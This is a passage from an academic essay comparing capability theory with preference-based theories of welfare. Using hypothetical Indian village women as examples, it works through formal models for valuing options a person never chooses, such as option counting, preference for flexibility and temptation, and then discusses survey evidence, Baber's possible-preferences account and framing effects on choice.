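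Dworkin's concern with the origins of wants requires less of her. She needs only a general objection to having her wants fixed by fear or habit, which most people probably have. That objection gives us a reason, from her own point of view, to discount her acceptance of her husband's spending, but it doesn't give us a preference for an equal share to replace it. Without that acceptance, she might want half his wages, or a husband who drinks less, or to live with her sister.

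Silva-Leander offers a way to fill the gap by defining meta-preferences as those that the members of a group share when they take a wider view and recognize a common interest. We might then attribute the group's meta-preference to Jayamma, even if she has never thought about the matter. The result depends heavily on which group we choose. Women who have organized against unequal pay might agree that household income should be shared, while her neighbours might agree that a man's wages are his to spend.

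### What meta-preferences leave out

Meta-preferences best account for capabilities that a person already regrets lacking, such as education or confidence in Meera's case. They can also account for intimidation, since few people are glad to find that they chose something out of fear. They don't reliably account for food for a woman who is ashamed of being hungry, or a fair share of income for one who has never thought about it.

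Second-order desires also leave out a part of capability that doesn't depend on what anyone desires. Frankfurt distinguishes freedom of the will, which is having the will one wants, from freedom of action, which is being able to do what one wants. He points out that someone can unknowingly lose the freedom to do something while his will remains as free as it was. Capability requires something closer to freedom of action. Suppose the literacy class closes and nobody tells Meera. If she had come to want to attend, the closure frustrates that want, and even a theory of actual preferences can count the loss. Now suppose another woman neither wanted to attend nor wanted to want to. The closure frustrates neither kind of desire, but Nussbaum would still say that she has lost something. To agree, a preference theorist would have to find some preference for having the class available.

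## How a preference account can value options never chosen

Sen's standard example of a valuable option that goes unchosen is food during a fast. Someone who fasts and someone who has nothing to eat may be equally undernourished, but a passage Robeyns quotes describes fasting as "choosing to starve when one does have other options". Sen calls a functioning that takes account of the alternatives a refined functioning.

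A preference theorist can usually tell a fasting person from a hungry one, because the hungry person wants food and the fasting person doesn't. The example tests the theory only if both people want the same thing. Suppose two women want to keep a religious fast today more than they want to eat, and only one of them has food in the house. Neither eats, and both do what they most want. The woman who never wanted to attend the literacy class is in a similar position, since she spends her evenings the same way after it closes.

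### Why the standard rule gives unchosen options no value

Call this woman Sunita, and give her the same three ways to spend an evening as Meera. She likes the sewing circle best, so let it have a utility of 10, against 6 for staying at home and 4 for the class. Economists normally value a menu by the best option on it:

V(*A*) = max *u*(*x*), where *x* ranges over the options in menu *A*.

Sunita's menu is worth 10 while the class is running and still worth 10 after it closes. This makes sense if she knows what she will want, finds it easy to choose, and cares only about where she spends the evening, because an option she won't take then makes no difference to her.

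But the rule also gives a value of 10 to a menu containing only the sewing circle. Sunita would lose nothing by this standard if the village council ordered her to go there every night. The alternatives below either set her preferences aside or give up one of the three assumptions.

### Counting the options

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, ask how much freedom a menu offers, and leave preferences out of it. They propose three axioms, or conditions that a ranking of menus should meet:

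- All menus with a single option offer the same freedom, because none of them offers a choice.
- A menu of two options offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
- Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change how they compare.

Together these axioms allow only one ranking. Take four options, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The menus {*a*} and {*c*} are equal by the first axiom, so {*a*, *b*} and {*c*, *b*} are equal by the third. In the same way, {*b*} and {*d*} are equal, so {*b*, *c*} and {*d*, *c*} are equal. Therefore {*a*, *b*} and {*c*, *d*} are equal, although they share no options. Similar steps show that any two menus of the same size are equal, and the second axiom makes larger menus better. The axioms therefore rank menus only by how many options they contain, which Pattanaik and Xu themselves call a "naive principle".

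If we measure Sunita's freedom by counting her options, it falls from 3 to 2 when the class closes, which fits Nussbaum's view that she has lost something. But it would fall by the same amount if she lost the option of spending her evenings carrying stones. Nussbaum thinks the class matters because of what reading makes possible, and a count of options leaves that out.

The third axiom is probably the one to give up, because it ignores similarity. Suppose one woman's menu has only the sewing circle at Asha's house, and another's has only the reading class. Neither woman has a choice. If a sewing circle at the house next door is added to both menus, the first woman can choose between two sewing circles, and the second can choose between sewing and learning to read, which seems to be a better choice to have.

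In *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, Puppe and Xu count only essential options, those whose removal from a menu would leave the person with less freedom. To compare two menus, they combine them and see which of the two contains more of the options that are essential to the combined menu. If every option is always essential, this is Pattanaik and Xu's count. If exactly one option on each menu is essential, it is the standard rule, with that option as the favourite. Most of the interesting possibilities lie between these two, but there the ranking can be cyclic. Puppe and Xu construct a case in which a menu of three options ranks above a menu of two, which ranks above a menu of one, which ranks above the menu of three.

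Their method also requires somebody to decide which options are essential. Puppe and Xu suggest that an option might be essential if it is best from at least one relevant point of view, which could be that of one of the person's different selves, a member of her society, or any reasonable person. Foster (2010), in *Notes on Effective Freedom*, also starts from a collection of preference orderings and gets the standard rule or the simple count, depending on which orderings he includes. If the collection includes preferences that the person doesn't have and never will, we need a reason to think they bear on *her* good. One proposal appeals to preferences she could easily have had. A more modest one uses only preferences she thinks she may have later.

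### Options she might come to want

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers someone who chooses a menu now and an option from it later. She never thinks a menu worse than a smaller menu contained in it. She may also prefer two menus combined to either of them alone, which the standard rule forbids, because the best option on the combined menu was already on one of the two. Kreps adds a condition to the effect that if some options add nothing to a menu, they still add nothing after the menu has grown. He proves that anyone whose preferences over menus meet these conditions chooses as if she were uncertain about her own future tastes:

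V(*A*) = the sum, over possible future tastes *s*, of max *u*ₛ(*x*).

Sunita can value a menu by finding the option she would choose under each set of tastes she might come to have, then weighting the values of those options by probability and adding them up. Suppose there is one chance in five, by her estimate, that she will want to read once her children start school. The class would then be worth 12 to her, staying at home 6 and the sewing circle 5. If her tastes stay as they are, her best option is worth 10 whether or not the class is open. With the class open, her menu is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.4. With it closed, she would stay at home if her tastes changed, so the menu is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2. The closure therefore lowers the menu's value by 1.2, even if her tastes never change and she never goes to the class.

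This is the most natural way for a preference theorist to value unchosen options, and it avoids the problem about carrying stones because an option that someone would not choose under any taste adds nothing. It also works well with informed preferences. Sunita may be sure that she will never want to read, but if most women in her position change their minds when their children start school, a well-informed estimate would give the class some value to her now.

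The value of an unchosen option is still instrumental, like the value of fire insurance on a house that never burns. If Sunita dies at eighty without ever having wanted to read, a preference theorist can say it was reasonable for her to want the class kept open. But the theorist can't say that its closing made her evenings worse, unless she worried about it.

Robeyns proposes that capabilities be judged partly by their robustness, meaning how likely a person is to succeed if she tries. In her example, an equally talented man and woman can both have a professional career, but bias makes the woman less likely to succeed. Kreps's formula can include this probability. If the teacher turns up only half the time, the class adds 0.6 to the value of Sunita's menu instead of 1.2. But the formula also depends on how likely she is to want the class, and Robeyns's measure doesn't. If that probability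 is zero, the class adds nothing, however reliably the teacher turns up.

Kreps's theorem also doesn't establish why a person prefers one menu to another. It starts from her preferences over menus and works back to a set of possible future tastes that would account for them. But a 20 per cent chance of wanting the class very much adds as much to the sum as a 40 per cent chance of wanting it half as much, so we can't tell the two apart from her choices of menu. Someone else with the same preferences over menus might simply like having a choice. The formula would describe this second person's choices correctly, but the explanation in terms of future tastes would be false.

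### Options that make her worse off

So far an extra option has been useless at worst. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, allow it to do harm. Their example is someone who decides in the morning to have a vegetarian lunch and knows that by noon she will crave a hamburger. She would rather go to a restaurant that doesn't serve hamburgers, even if she could resist one. They give her two utility functions. The first, *u*, measures how good she thinks an option is when she can commit herself to it in advance. The second, *v*, measures how strongly it tempts her at the time. The value of a menu is

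V(*A*) = max [*u*(*x*) + *v*(*x*)] − max *v*(*y*),

where *x* and *y* both range over the options on the menu. She picks the option with the highest total of *u* and *v*, and then pays for the strongest temptation on the menu. If the most tempting option is also the one she picks, the two *v* terms cancel and she gets just its *u*.

Suppose home is tempting for Sunita at the end of a long day, with a *v* of 3, and the other two options have a *v* of 0. If the sewing circle is her only option, her menu is worth 10. If she can also stay at home, the sewing circle still has the higher total, 10 against 9, so she goes, but the menu is worth only 10 − 3 = 7 because resisting the temptation takes away 3. If home had a *v* of 5, its total would be 11, she would stay in, and the menu would be worth 11 − 5 = 6, the same as if home were her only option.

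The table applies all four rules to five menus. Each column uses a different scale, so numbers are comparable only within a column.

| Menu | Best option | Counting | Flexibility | Temptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sewing circle, home, class | 10 | 3 | 10.4 | 7 |
| Sewing circle, home | 10 | 2 | 9.2 | 7 |
| Home, class | 6 | 2 | 7.2 | 6 |
| Sewing circle | 10 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Home | 6 | 1 | 6 | 6 |

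Closing the class takes Sunita from the first row to the second. This is a loss for her if we count options or allow for changes in her tastes, but not on the other two rules. The second and fourth rows show that a preference theory, unlike counting, can rank Sunita as better off without the option of staying at home. Earlier economists had treated the morning self and the later self as having different preferences, so that removing a temptation helped one and hurt the other. Gul and Pesendorfer describe one person with stable preferences who is better off without the temptation.

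Puppe and Xu regard it as uncontroversial that expanding a menu can never reduce freedom. Gul and Pesendorfer's view is compatible with this, because they don't claim that removing an option makes anyone freer. A capability theorist can also accept that removing an option can make a person better off, since Sen allows that more choice can make a life worse. But that possibility counts against measuring how well off a person is by the size of her capability set alone.

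Gul and Pesendorfer assume that an alternative nobody chooses "cannot increase the utility of the decision-maker". They therefore adopt as their main axiom that if someone likes menu *A* at least as much as menu *B*, then *A* and *B* combined must come somewhere between the two. In Kreps's model, a person can prefer the combined menu to both. The example of the fast suggests that an unchosen alternative can sometimes increase utility.

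### Describing an act by what else was possible

Both women go without food, but only one has food in the house. If the woman with the empty cupboard wanted only to go without food, she got what she wanted. But people who fast as an act of devotion usually want to give something up, and she has nothing to give up. On Sen's description, she isn't fasting at all. The food in the other woman's house therefore helps satisfy her actual preference to give something up, although she won't eat it.

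A preference account can give value to unchosen options if it lets people have preferences over pairs of an option and the menu it was chosen from. Someone can then prefer going without food when she could have eaten to going without food when there was none. Gul and Pesendorfer use the same kind of pair to define temptation. On their definition, a hamburger tempts someone if she would rather have the vegetarian dish from a menu without hamburgers than the same dish from a menu with them. Using pairs doesn't determine whether an unchosen option helps or harms, and it may do both. For example, food in the house can make a fast a sacrifice and also harder to keep.

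This gives preference theorists another way to distinguish the nun from Jayamma. The nun wanted to renounce possessions, which she could do only if she could have had some. Jayamma was not renouncing higher wages when she accepted low ones. So a preference theorist can appeal to what the nun wants, without a list of what is good for people, to explain why it matters to her that she could have lived otherwise.

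This approach is harder to apply to Sunita, because sewing is the same activity whether or not the class is open. She may still prefer (sewing circle, with the class open) to (sewing circle, with the class closed), perhaps because she likes to think that she sews by choice. If so, losing the class makes her worse off even if she is certain that her tastes won't change. If she has no such preference, comparing the pairs doesn't change the verdict.

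Preference theorists have to be careful here, because pairs make it very easy to agree with Nussbaum. For any capability she names, they could stipulate that everybody prefers to have it on the menu, but then they would be copying her verdicts. Robeyns describes a capability theorist's version of this move, in which the economist Marc Fleurbaey treats the exercise of choice as one more functioning. He can say that choosing is valuable whatever people think of it, but a preference theorist has to show that people do care about having the choice.

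### Whether people value options for themselves

Many people seem to value freedom of choice for itself. For *Freedom Counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2023) surveyed 4,902 people in ten countries. They described two men who each needed four days in hospital to recover from a minor operation, and whose insurance plans covered different hospitals. The surgery would be equally good everywhere, but the hospitals had scores out of 100 for their staff and their comfort. For each of 15 pairs of plans, participants said which man had more freedom of choice, which hospital was best, and which plan was better all things considered. Ferreira and colleagues counted an answer as evidence that a participant valued freedom for itself if she thought one plan offered more freedom but not a better best hospital, and still judged it the better plan.

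Almost all participants had at least one chance to give such an answer, and 85 per cent of them did so at least once. Participants gave it in 48 per cent of the cases where they could have. Among those who thought the plan with less freedom had a better top hospital in at least one pair, 34 per cent still preferred the plan with more freedom at least once.

Flexibility can't explain all of this. In several pairs, the larger plan differed only by including an extra hospital that was worse on both scores than one already in the plan. Nobody who cared only about staff and comfort could come to prefer the extra hospital. It might be closer to home, but that is an unlikely reason to want a hospital with scores of 20 and 30.

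Participants disagreed about whether adding a very bad hospital made a plan better. In one pair, both plans covered two good hospitals, and the larger plan also covered the very bad one. About 55 per cent of participants thought the larger plan offered more freedom. Asked which plan was better overall, 25 per cent chose the larger, 28 per cent the smaller, and 48 per cent said they were equally good. When the extra hospital was only slightly worse than the others, 41 per cent chose the larger plan and 15 per cent the smaller. So an option's quality affects whether people think it worth having, even if they have no reason to pick it.

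For the very bad hospital, these plain percentages are a better guide than the paper's measure of intrinsic value, which is 49 per cent for this pair. That measure includes participants who thought the *smaller* plan offered more freedom and was better, and the published totals imply that they gave at least a quarter of the answers behind the 49 per cent. Perhaps they felt that a dreadful option gets in the way, but they do not value having more options.

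Ferreira and colleagues also matched each participant to the rule that best fitted their answers. When participants judged freedom, 68 per cent fitted a rule based mainly on the number of options. When they judged which plan was better overall, only 16 per cent did, and 37 per cent fitted a rule based on the best option. Pattanaik and Xu's count of options is therefore quite close to what people mean by freedom, but it poorly describes what they think makes someone better off.

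Participants in this survey judged other people's insurance and had nothing at stake. They also answered the question about the better plan last, on the same screen as the question about freedom, which may have prompted them to give freedom some weight. Ferreira and colleagues varied the order of the first two questions and found much the same results, but both versions could have prompted participants in this way.

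Laboratory experiments with real payoffs provide some independent support. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) let one participant keep the right to make a decision or hand it to somebody else, and had her state what the other person would have to do before she would give it up. They then measured how much she valued the gambles produced by keeping control and by giving it up, with no decision attached. If she had kept control when giving it up would have brought her the gamble she valued more, the difference shows how much she valued deciding in itself. The large majority of participants valued the right to decide beyond any benefit it brought them.

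Wanting to decide isn't quite the same as wanting more options. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, ran versions of the experiment in France and Japan to separate three motives: not wanting to be subject to someone else's decision, wanting to affect other people's payoffs, and wanting to carry out one's own decision. Only the first and third are very relevant to Sunita. She might not mind the class closing because the teacher moved away, but still object if her husband's family had it closed.

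Some experiments, however, suggest that people don't always want more options. Ferreira and colleagues report an experiment by Séverine Toussaert in which more than a quarter of participants preferred to remove tempting options from their menus. In another, by Fabrice Le Lec and Benoît Tarroux, participants valued a menu less than the option they liked best on it, perhaps because they feared choosing badly. These results support preference theories, which can count an extra option as a benefit to those who want it and a disadvantage to those who don't. They weaken the claim that the two standards always agree, because Nussbaum's list is the same for everyone.

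### Someone who is indifferent to her other options

Suppose Sunita will never want to attend the class, and a well-informed observer would agree. She gets no pleasure from knowing it is there, attaches no meaning to sewing by choice, and wouldn't pay anything to keep the class open. Then closing it leaves her no worse off on any theory that judges her well-being by her preferences, but Nussbaum still counts it as a loss.

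Probably few people are like this, since most seem to value having a choice at least a little. But such a person is possible, and it would be a mistake to insist that she must secretly care. Is it a defect in a preference theory that it implies no loss in her case?

A theory based on actual preferences seems to excuse an official too easily. Suppose some women in a village are unhappy because their reading class has closed. An official could reopen it or run a campaign that persuades them reading isn't for women like them. If the campaign works completely, nobody in the village wants the class any more. The women still lack it by the capability standard, but under a theory based on actual preferences, the only remaining grounds for complaint are the wishes they had before.

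This is a strong objection to counting actual preferences, but Sunita as we have described her is not a victim of the campaign. An informed-preference theorist can object to the campaign because it works by giving the women a false picture of themselves. If Sunita's indifference has a similar history, her case is like Jayamma's, and the question is whether she would still be indifferent after better information and reflection. To isolate the value of unchosen options, we need a case where nothing is wrong with her indifference. She might, for example, read three languages and not need a literacy class.

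In that case it is hard to believe that the closure harms her, and Nussbaum need not disagree, since the woman still has the capability that the class was meant to provide. Suppose instead that she loses an option she can't get any other way. She has thought carefully about politics, finds it tedious, and will never vote, and the government takes away her right to vote. Most people would say this wrongs her. It is much less clear that it makes her life worse, if she isn't insulted, every election turns out as it would have anyway, and nobody treats her differently.

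A preference theorist can accept that this woman has been wronged. The theorist may say that people are entitled to certain options whether or not they want them, and that entitlements are a different subject from welfare. There are also good practical reasons to give everybody the vote, since no official can tell who is permanently indifferent, and an official with the power to decide would probably abuse it. Nussbaum's list is political, so much of what she wants to say about this woman is compatible with a preference theory of how well the woman's life is going.

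A capability theorist can go further and say, as Sen sometimes does, that freedom is part of a good life in itself, so the woman who finds politics tedious is worse off even if nothing she cares about has changed. But the most persuasive evidence for this view, the fasting example, depends on what the person fasting wants to do. When someone doesn't care about the alternatives at all, as this woman doesn't, we still have a strong intuition that she has been treated unjustly but only a weak one that she is *worse off*.

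A theory of welfare is not seriously flawed if it gives no value to options a person is indifferent to, provided that her indifference is well informed and she has not merely learned to do without them. But this is a serious flaw in a standard for judging governments, because an official who went only by preferences, however well informed, could take the vote from anyone who would never miss it without doing anything wrong by that standard.

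## Capability as the satisfaction of preferences a person could easily have had

On Kreps's formula, the literacy class is worth something to Sunita only if there is some chance she will come to want it. The philosopher H. E. Baber gives the class value even if there is no such chance, provided Sunita *could easily have* wanted it. In *Worlds, Capabilities and Well-Being* (2010), she rebuilds Sen's approach as a theory on which only the satisfaction of preferences has value, but possible preferences count as well as actual ones. If this works, a preference theorist can agree with Nussbaum that people lose something when an option they don't care about disappears, without needing a list of what is good for people.

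### Relevance and fruitfulness

Philosophers use "possible world" for a complete way things might have gone. A world in which Sunita's sister learned to read and Sunita wanted to copy her is very like ours, while one in which Sunita wants to be a deep-sea diver is much further away. Baber holds that the more closely Sunita's psychology and circumstances in another world resemble her actual ones, the more her preferences there bear on how well off she actually is.

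Baber also defines capability by closeness. A person has a capability if a world in which she has the functioning is close to ours, whether or not her own choice separates the two worlds. Suppose Sunita's father-in-law tosses a coin to decide whether she may go to the class, and it comes up tails, so she can't go. On Baber's definition she seems to have had the capability, because she very nearly went, but on Sen's she didn't, because the decision was never hers.

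The other idea the theory needs is fruitfulness. A state of affairs is fruitful if it is compatible with many other states that would satisfy the person's actual or nearby preferences. Baber's example of a fruitless state is the amputation of a healthy limb. Someone who wants this and gets it has satisfied a preference, but she can no longer do many things she could easily have wanted to do.

On this theory, a contented but deprived person counts as badly off, even if we don't assume that schooling, for example, is good for human beings in general. Her actual preferences are modest and she has satisfied them. But she could easily have had others, and most of those would have required money, schooling or freedom of movement that she doesn't have. Because her circumstances satisfy few of the preferences she could easily have had, she has little of what the theory counts as good.

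Baber accepts that the verdicts will then vary from person to person. She imagines having enough money for either breast augmentation, which would let her work as a stripper, or a course in electronics. She would be better off with the course, because she would hate stripping. She adds that being a technician isn't inherently better than being a stripper, so a woman with different tastes might be better off with the surgery.

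### A worked example

Jayamma's marriage is a good test, because better information did not obviously change the verdict on it. Suppose again that she would turn down an equal share of her husband's wages. In one life her husband keeps his wages, and in the other they share them. The table gives her actual preference a weight of 1 and each nearby preference a weight below 1, with more weight for those she could more easily have had. The numbers are illustrative, and the example assumes that all the preferences are equally strong.

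| Preference | Which life satisfies it | Narrow weight | Wide weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| That he keeps his wages (actual) | He keeps them | 1 | 1 |
| To be known as an uncomplaining wife | He keeps them | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| To save for old age | They share | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| To pay for the children's schooling | They share | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| To work fewer days at the kiln | They share | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| **Total if he keeps his wages** | | **1.3** | **1.3** |
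| **Total if they share** | | **0.9** | **1.5** |

Jayamma is better off if they share under the wide weights, although she would refuse to, and better off if he keeps his wages under the narrow weights. She and her household are the same in both columns. We get the narrow weights by holding her upbringing and village fixed and imagining only that she had a different conversation one evening. We get the wide weights by allowing that a neighbour might have started a savings group when they were both young.

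Baber treats it as an empirical conjecture that Jayamma could easily have wanted higher pay and control over her earnings. Her evidence is that the poor women in Nussbaum's stories are eager to join co-operatives and small-loan schemes once they see the benefits, and need no elaborate therapy first. This evidence is reasonable, and we could even try to measure how easily Jayamma could have had a given preference. If six in ten similar women start saving within a month of being able to, a weight of 0.6 for saving seems about right. But the proportion would probably depend on whether "similar" means women at the same kiln or women of her age across India.

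### People who preferred the better life all along

Baber later argued that most of the women in these stories preferred better conditions from the start, which would make merely possible preferences unnecessary in their cases. In *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017) she defines a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another after due deliberation and with all the relevant information, which makes it an informed preference. Like Harsanyi, she separates preferences from cravings, which can fade while the disposition remains. As a dieter she no longer craves cheese, but she would still choose it if it didn't make her gain weight.

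Baber uses this distinction to explain why improving a person's life is better than reconciling her to it. Both satisfy her preference not to feel frustrated, but only improving her life also gives her what she would have chosen.

Preferences are also comparative, so someone who accepts bad conditions may only be showing that she prefers them to something worse. Vasanti, another of Nussbaum's subjects, stayed for years with a husband who beat her. Nussbaum, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, suggests that Vasanti thought abuse painful and bad but part of a woman's lot. Baber reconstructs her ranking as follows:

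1. a home and no beatings
2. a home and occasional beatings
3. no home and no beatings

Vasanti believed that only the second and third were open to her. Against custom, her own family took her back, and she left once she knew they would. Her earlier choice to stay showed that she preferred the beatings to destitution, but she could still have wanted very much to be safe.

It is harder for Baber to explain why some women seem to endorse the rules that harm them. She cites a global survey in which at least a third of women in 19 countries agreed that a husband can be justified in beating his wife. She suspects that many of them thought the question was about what local custom permits. In Nigeria the proportion fell from 44 per cent in 2003 to 21 per cent in 2013, and in other research women with more schooling and wealth were less likely to accept beatings. Baber takes this as a sign that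 women answer differently once they know how other people live. That is plausible, but we would see the same figures if schooling changed women's values instead of informing them.

Baber's example of a real change of preference is the case of the bank employees whom robbers took hostage in Stockholm in 1973. One hostage begged the prime minister to let her leave with the robbers. Unlike Vasanti and the women in the village near Mahabubnagar, the hostages did not take their chance to escape. Baber concludes that adaptive preferences exist but are much rarer than critics suppose.

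Checking what people do when a better option appears is a good test, and it probably settles many supposed cases of adaptation. But the stories are a poor sample for judging how rare adaptation is, since a woman who refused every offer of help would be less likely to appear in a book about how women's lives improved. Baber allows that some women might still prefer to live under rules that subordinate them, even with all the relevant information. The Jayamma in the table is such a woman, so Baber needs the argument about possible preferences to cover her case.

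Baber also concludes that consciousness-raising programmes are wasteful and humiliating, and that poor women need money and public goods such as decent roads and reliable electricity. Her diagnosis doesn't fully support this. She says that the village women lacked information about what was open to them, and on her reading the programme supplied it. With money, Vasanti could have lived somewhere else, but she still wouldn't have known that her family would take her back.

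### Preferences a reasonable person might have

Pattanaik and Xu first ranked menus without reference to preferences, and so arrived at a simple count of options. In *On Preference and Freedom* (1998) they instead explore the preference orderings "that a reasonable person may possibly have". These orderings need not be close to those of the person who has the menu. They are also measuring how much freedom she has, not how well off she is.

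Foster's *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (2010) gives one way to use such a set of orderings, although his orderings are ones the person herself may turn out to have. On his rule, one menu offers at least as much freedom as another if every ordering in the set ranks its best option at least as high as the other's best option. Suppose the jobs at the kiln are carrying, moulding and firing bricks. A woman who can choose between carrying and moulding has more freedom than one who can only carry, if some reasonable person would rather mould. But the rule can't rank a menu with only moulding against one with carrying and firing, because people who like moulding best would pick the first menu and people who like firing best would pick the second.

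The rankings of menus therefore depend on which preference orderings we admit. If we admit every logically possible ordering, Foster's rule ranks one menu above another only when the first contains everything on the second and something more.

On this view, the woman who finds politics tedious has less freedom once the government takes her vote away, whatever she is like, because plenty of reasonable people want to vote. On Baber's theory, how much she loses depends on how easily she herself could have wanted to vote. A common set of orderings is better for judging governments, which can't investigate each citizen's possible preferences, but it doesn't show that this woman is worse off.

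### Whether "nearby" and "reasonable" bring objective value back

"Reasonable" is difficult to explain without relying on a view about what is good. If reasonable preferences are those that people in the society have, we can find out what they are. But if we consult only the women at a kiln, and none of them wants to mould bricks, the chance to do so counts as adding nothing to their freedom. We probably should include the men's preferences too, but then we have judged that the difference between men and women is irrelevant here. If a preference is reasonable whenever it is consistent, we are back to admitting every ordering. And if reasonable preferences are those worth having, we are already relying on a view about what is good, and could have started with Nussbaum's list of capabilities.

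Which worlds count as "nearby" depends on which similarities we decide matter most, although the word sounds more like a matter of fact. Suppose one village council rejected a school by a single vote, and in the next village nobody ever proposed one. If political circumstances count, girls in the first village could more easily have gone to school and come to value it, so they lose more by having no school. It is odd for their welfare to depend on how close the vote was. If only psychology counts, a girl whose upbringing has made her completely resigned has few nearby preferences for anything better.

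Baber accepts something like the second result. She concedes that some women may be so beaten down that their desire for a better life is remote. If it would take "aggressive therapy, propaganda and extensive character remodeling" to produce the desire, she thinks we do question the value of the programme. This is consistent, and it is a fair warning against trying to convert people to a different way of life. But it also means that the loss is smallest where oppression is deepest. An official who campaigned against women's reading for forty years instead of one could make the wish to read so remote that, on this theory, closing the class would be almost no loss to the women.

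Nearby preferences can also be worse than the actual one. Jayamma could perhaps as easily have wanted to hand over her own wages too, which would count in favour of the unequal household. Baber's argument works only if deprivation would frustrate more nearby preferences than it would satisfy. This is very likely for money, because people can use it for so many purposes, and Baber calls money "the permanent possibility of preference satisfaction". It is less certain for a say in local government.

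### Whether a preference nobody holds can benefit anyone

If the class stays open and Sunita never wants to read, it is hard to say who benefits, because the Sunita who wanted to read doesn't exist. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* draws on a distinction between two versions of preference theory. On the first, the good thing is the satisfaction of a preference, which requires somebody to have the preference and to get what she prefers. A merely possible preference can't contribute this kind of good to Sunita's actual life. On the second, the good thing is the object she prefers, and her preference is what makes it good for her. Baber would do better with the second version, but she still has to explain how a preference that Sunita never has can make a class good for Sunita as she is.

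Rosati's objection about authority, which Murphy also discusses, is less of a problem for Baber than for defenders of a fully informed self, since nearby versions of Sunita are by definition very like her. But we listen to an informed self mainly because she knows more than we do. A nearby Sunita who wants to read may know nothing that the actual Sunita doesn't, and it is unclear why the actual Sunita should care that this other version wants something different.

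Baber's best reply is probably that it is good to be secure. If your circumstances would have suited you whatever you had wanted, your good fortune doesn't depend on your tastes. That seems attractive while Sunita is alive and her tastes might change. It is harder to believe about two women who both died at eighty after spending their evenings sewing and never wanting anything else. If only one of them lived near a class, Baber has to say that her life went slightly better. Capability theorists who value freedom in itself would agree, but many people are drawn to preference theories because they doubt such claims.

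### Trivial options

There are far more trivial things that Sunita could easily have wanted than important ones. Suppose one village has a literacy class and a shop that sells bangles in one colour, while another has no class but a shop that sells them in forty. If each colour has a weight of 0.5 and reading has a weight of 0.4, and we add up every nearby preference that each village could satisfy, the first scores 0.9 and the second scores 20.

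Counting the colours separately is part of the mistake. Each possible version of Sunita has a favourite colour, and the second shop can give her only that one. If we average how well each village would suit each version of her, the forty colours together add no more than a favourite colour is worth to her. We also have to allow for strength of preference, since a version who wants to read would presumably care about reading far more than any version cares about bangles. That requires comparing how much different possible people care, and Baber's account of preference as a ranking gives no way to do this.

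With rankings alone, Foster's rule can't compare the two villages if even one ordering puts the choice of colours above the class. Foster also discusses a method from the economist Kenneth Arrow that gives each ordering a probability and adds up the value of the best option under each. If every logically possible ordering is equally likely, this can reduce to counting options, and the village with the forty-colour shop again ranks higher. So the problem is worst when we admit the most orderings, and we can exclude some only by relying on disputed ideas of what is nearby or reasonable.

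Fruitfulness helps if we define it as the number of other preferences that a state makes it possible to satisfy. Literacy is fruitful in this sense, because someone who can read can check a bill, follow the instructions on a medicine, write to her sister or take a job that she couldn't otherwise have done. Owning a red bangle makes it possible to satisfy few other preferences, though on a literal reading it would count as very fruitful because it is compatible with nearly everything else that Sunita might want.

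## Opportunity as a standard when preferences are incoherent

Every theory so far assumes that a person has definite preferences, even if they aren't the ones she acts on. Harsanyi assumes there is something Jayamma would want if she were fully informed, and Baber assumes there are things she could easily have wanted. But people's choices often depend on how the options are presented, even when the presentation doesn't affect what they will get. If the same is true of informed people, there may sometimes be no true preference to find.

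### One choice, two answers

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe an experiment in which Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked students what a coffee mug was worth to them. Some students chose between a mug and each of a range of sums of money. The experimenters gave the others a mug first and asked whether they would sell it back for each sum. Every student would leave with either a mug or some money, so the two groups had the same options. Yet the median value of the mug was $3.12 for the students who chose and $7.12 for those who sold. No student answered both questions, but the experimenters assigned them to groups at random, so the framing very probably caused the difference. The usual explanation is that people give more weight to losing something than to gaining it.

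Suppose a village council offers each household either a card for a year's free treatment at a clinic or 500 rupees. Kamala takes the money, because the card seems worth about 300 rupees to her. If the council had given her the card first and then offered to buy it back for 500, she would have kept it, because she wouldn't have sold it for less than 700. She knows what the clinic offers, and she understands that either way she will end up with the card or 500 rupees.

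Harsanyi's conditions don't determine which choice to count. Kamala isn't missing any facts, and although careful reasoning might show her that her two answers conflict, it wouldn't show her which to give up. Perhaps the thought of losing the card made her overvalue it, or perhaps she appreciated the clinic only when she imagined doing without it. Brandt's procedure, in which she vividly pictures both outcomes, could support either choice, depending on whether she pictures the card as something to gain or to lose. Her second-order desires could settle the matter if she wished she were less attached to what she has, but she may have no such wish.

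Some inconsistent choices are easier to judge. Infante and colleagues mention customers who buy energy on a complicated tariff when another supplier sells the same energy for less. We can call this a mistake because it's safe to assume they would rather pay less, and the prices don't depend on how anybody sees them. We have no such independent way to rank a clinic card against 500 rupees.

### Ranking only what never flips

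Behavioural welfare economists accept evidence of this kind but still try to judge policies by people's preferences. Most of them treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to recover what the person would have chosen without the mistakes, which the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls preference purification. For example, Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker consider a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only her inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. They estimate from the answers how far she overweights losses and misjudges probabilities, remove both effects, and let the doctor use the corrected preferences. The same method would presumably value Kamala's card at about 300 rupees, but only because it assumes from the start that the extra weight on losses is an error.

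In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2009) count *x* as better than *y* for a person only if she never chooses *y* when *x* is also available. They don't try to decide which choice is mistaken. They compare her choices across ancillary conditions, which are features of a situation that may affect what she does but that a planner doesn't treat as relevant to her welfare, such as whether she is choosing the card or selling it.

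| Money offered | If she chooses | If she already has the card | Which is better for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 rupees | takes the card | keeps the card | the card |
| 400 rupees | takes the money | keeps the card | unranked |
| 600 rupees | takes the money | keeps the card | unranked |
| 800 rupees | takes the money | sells the card | the money |

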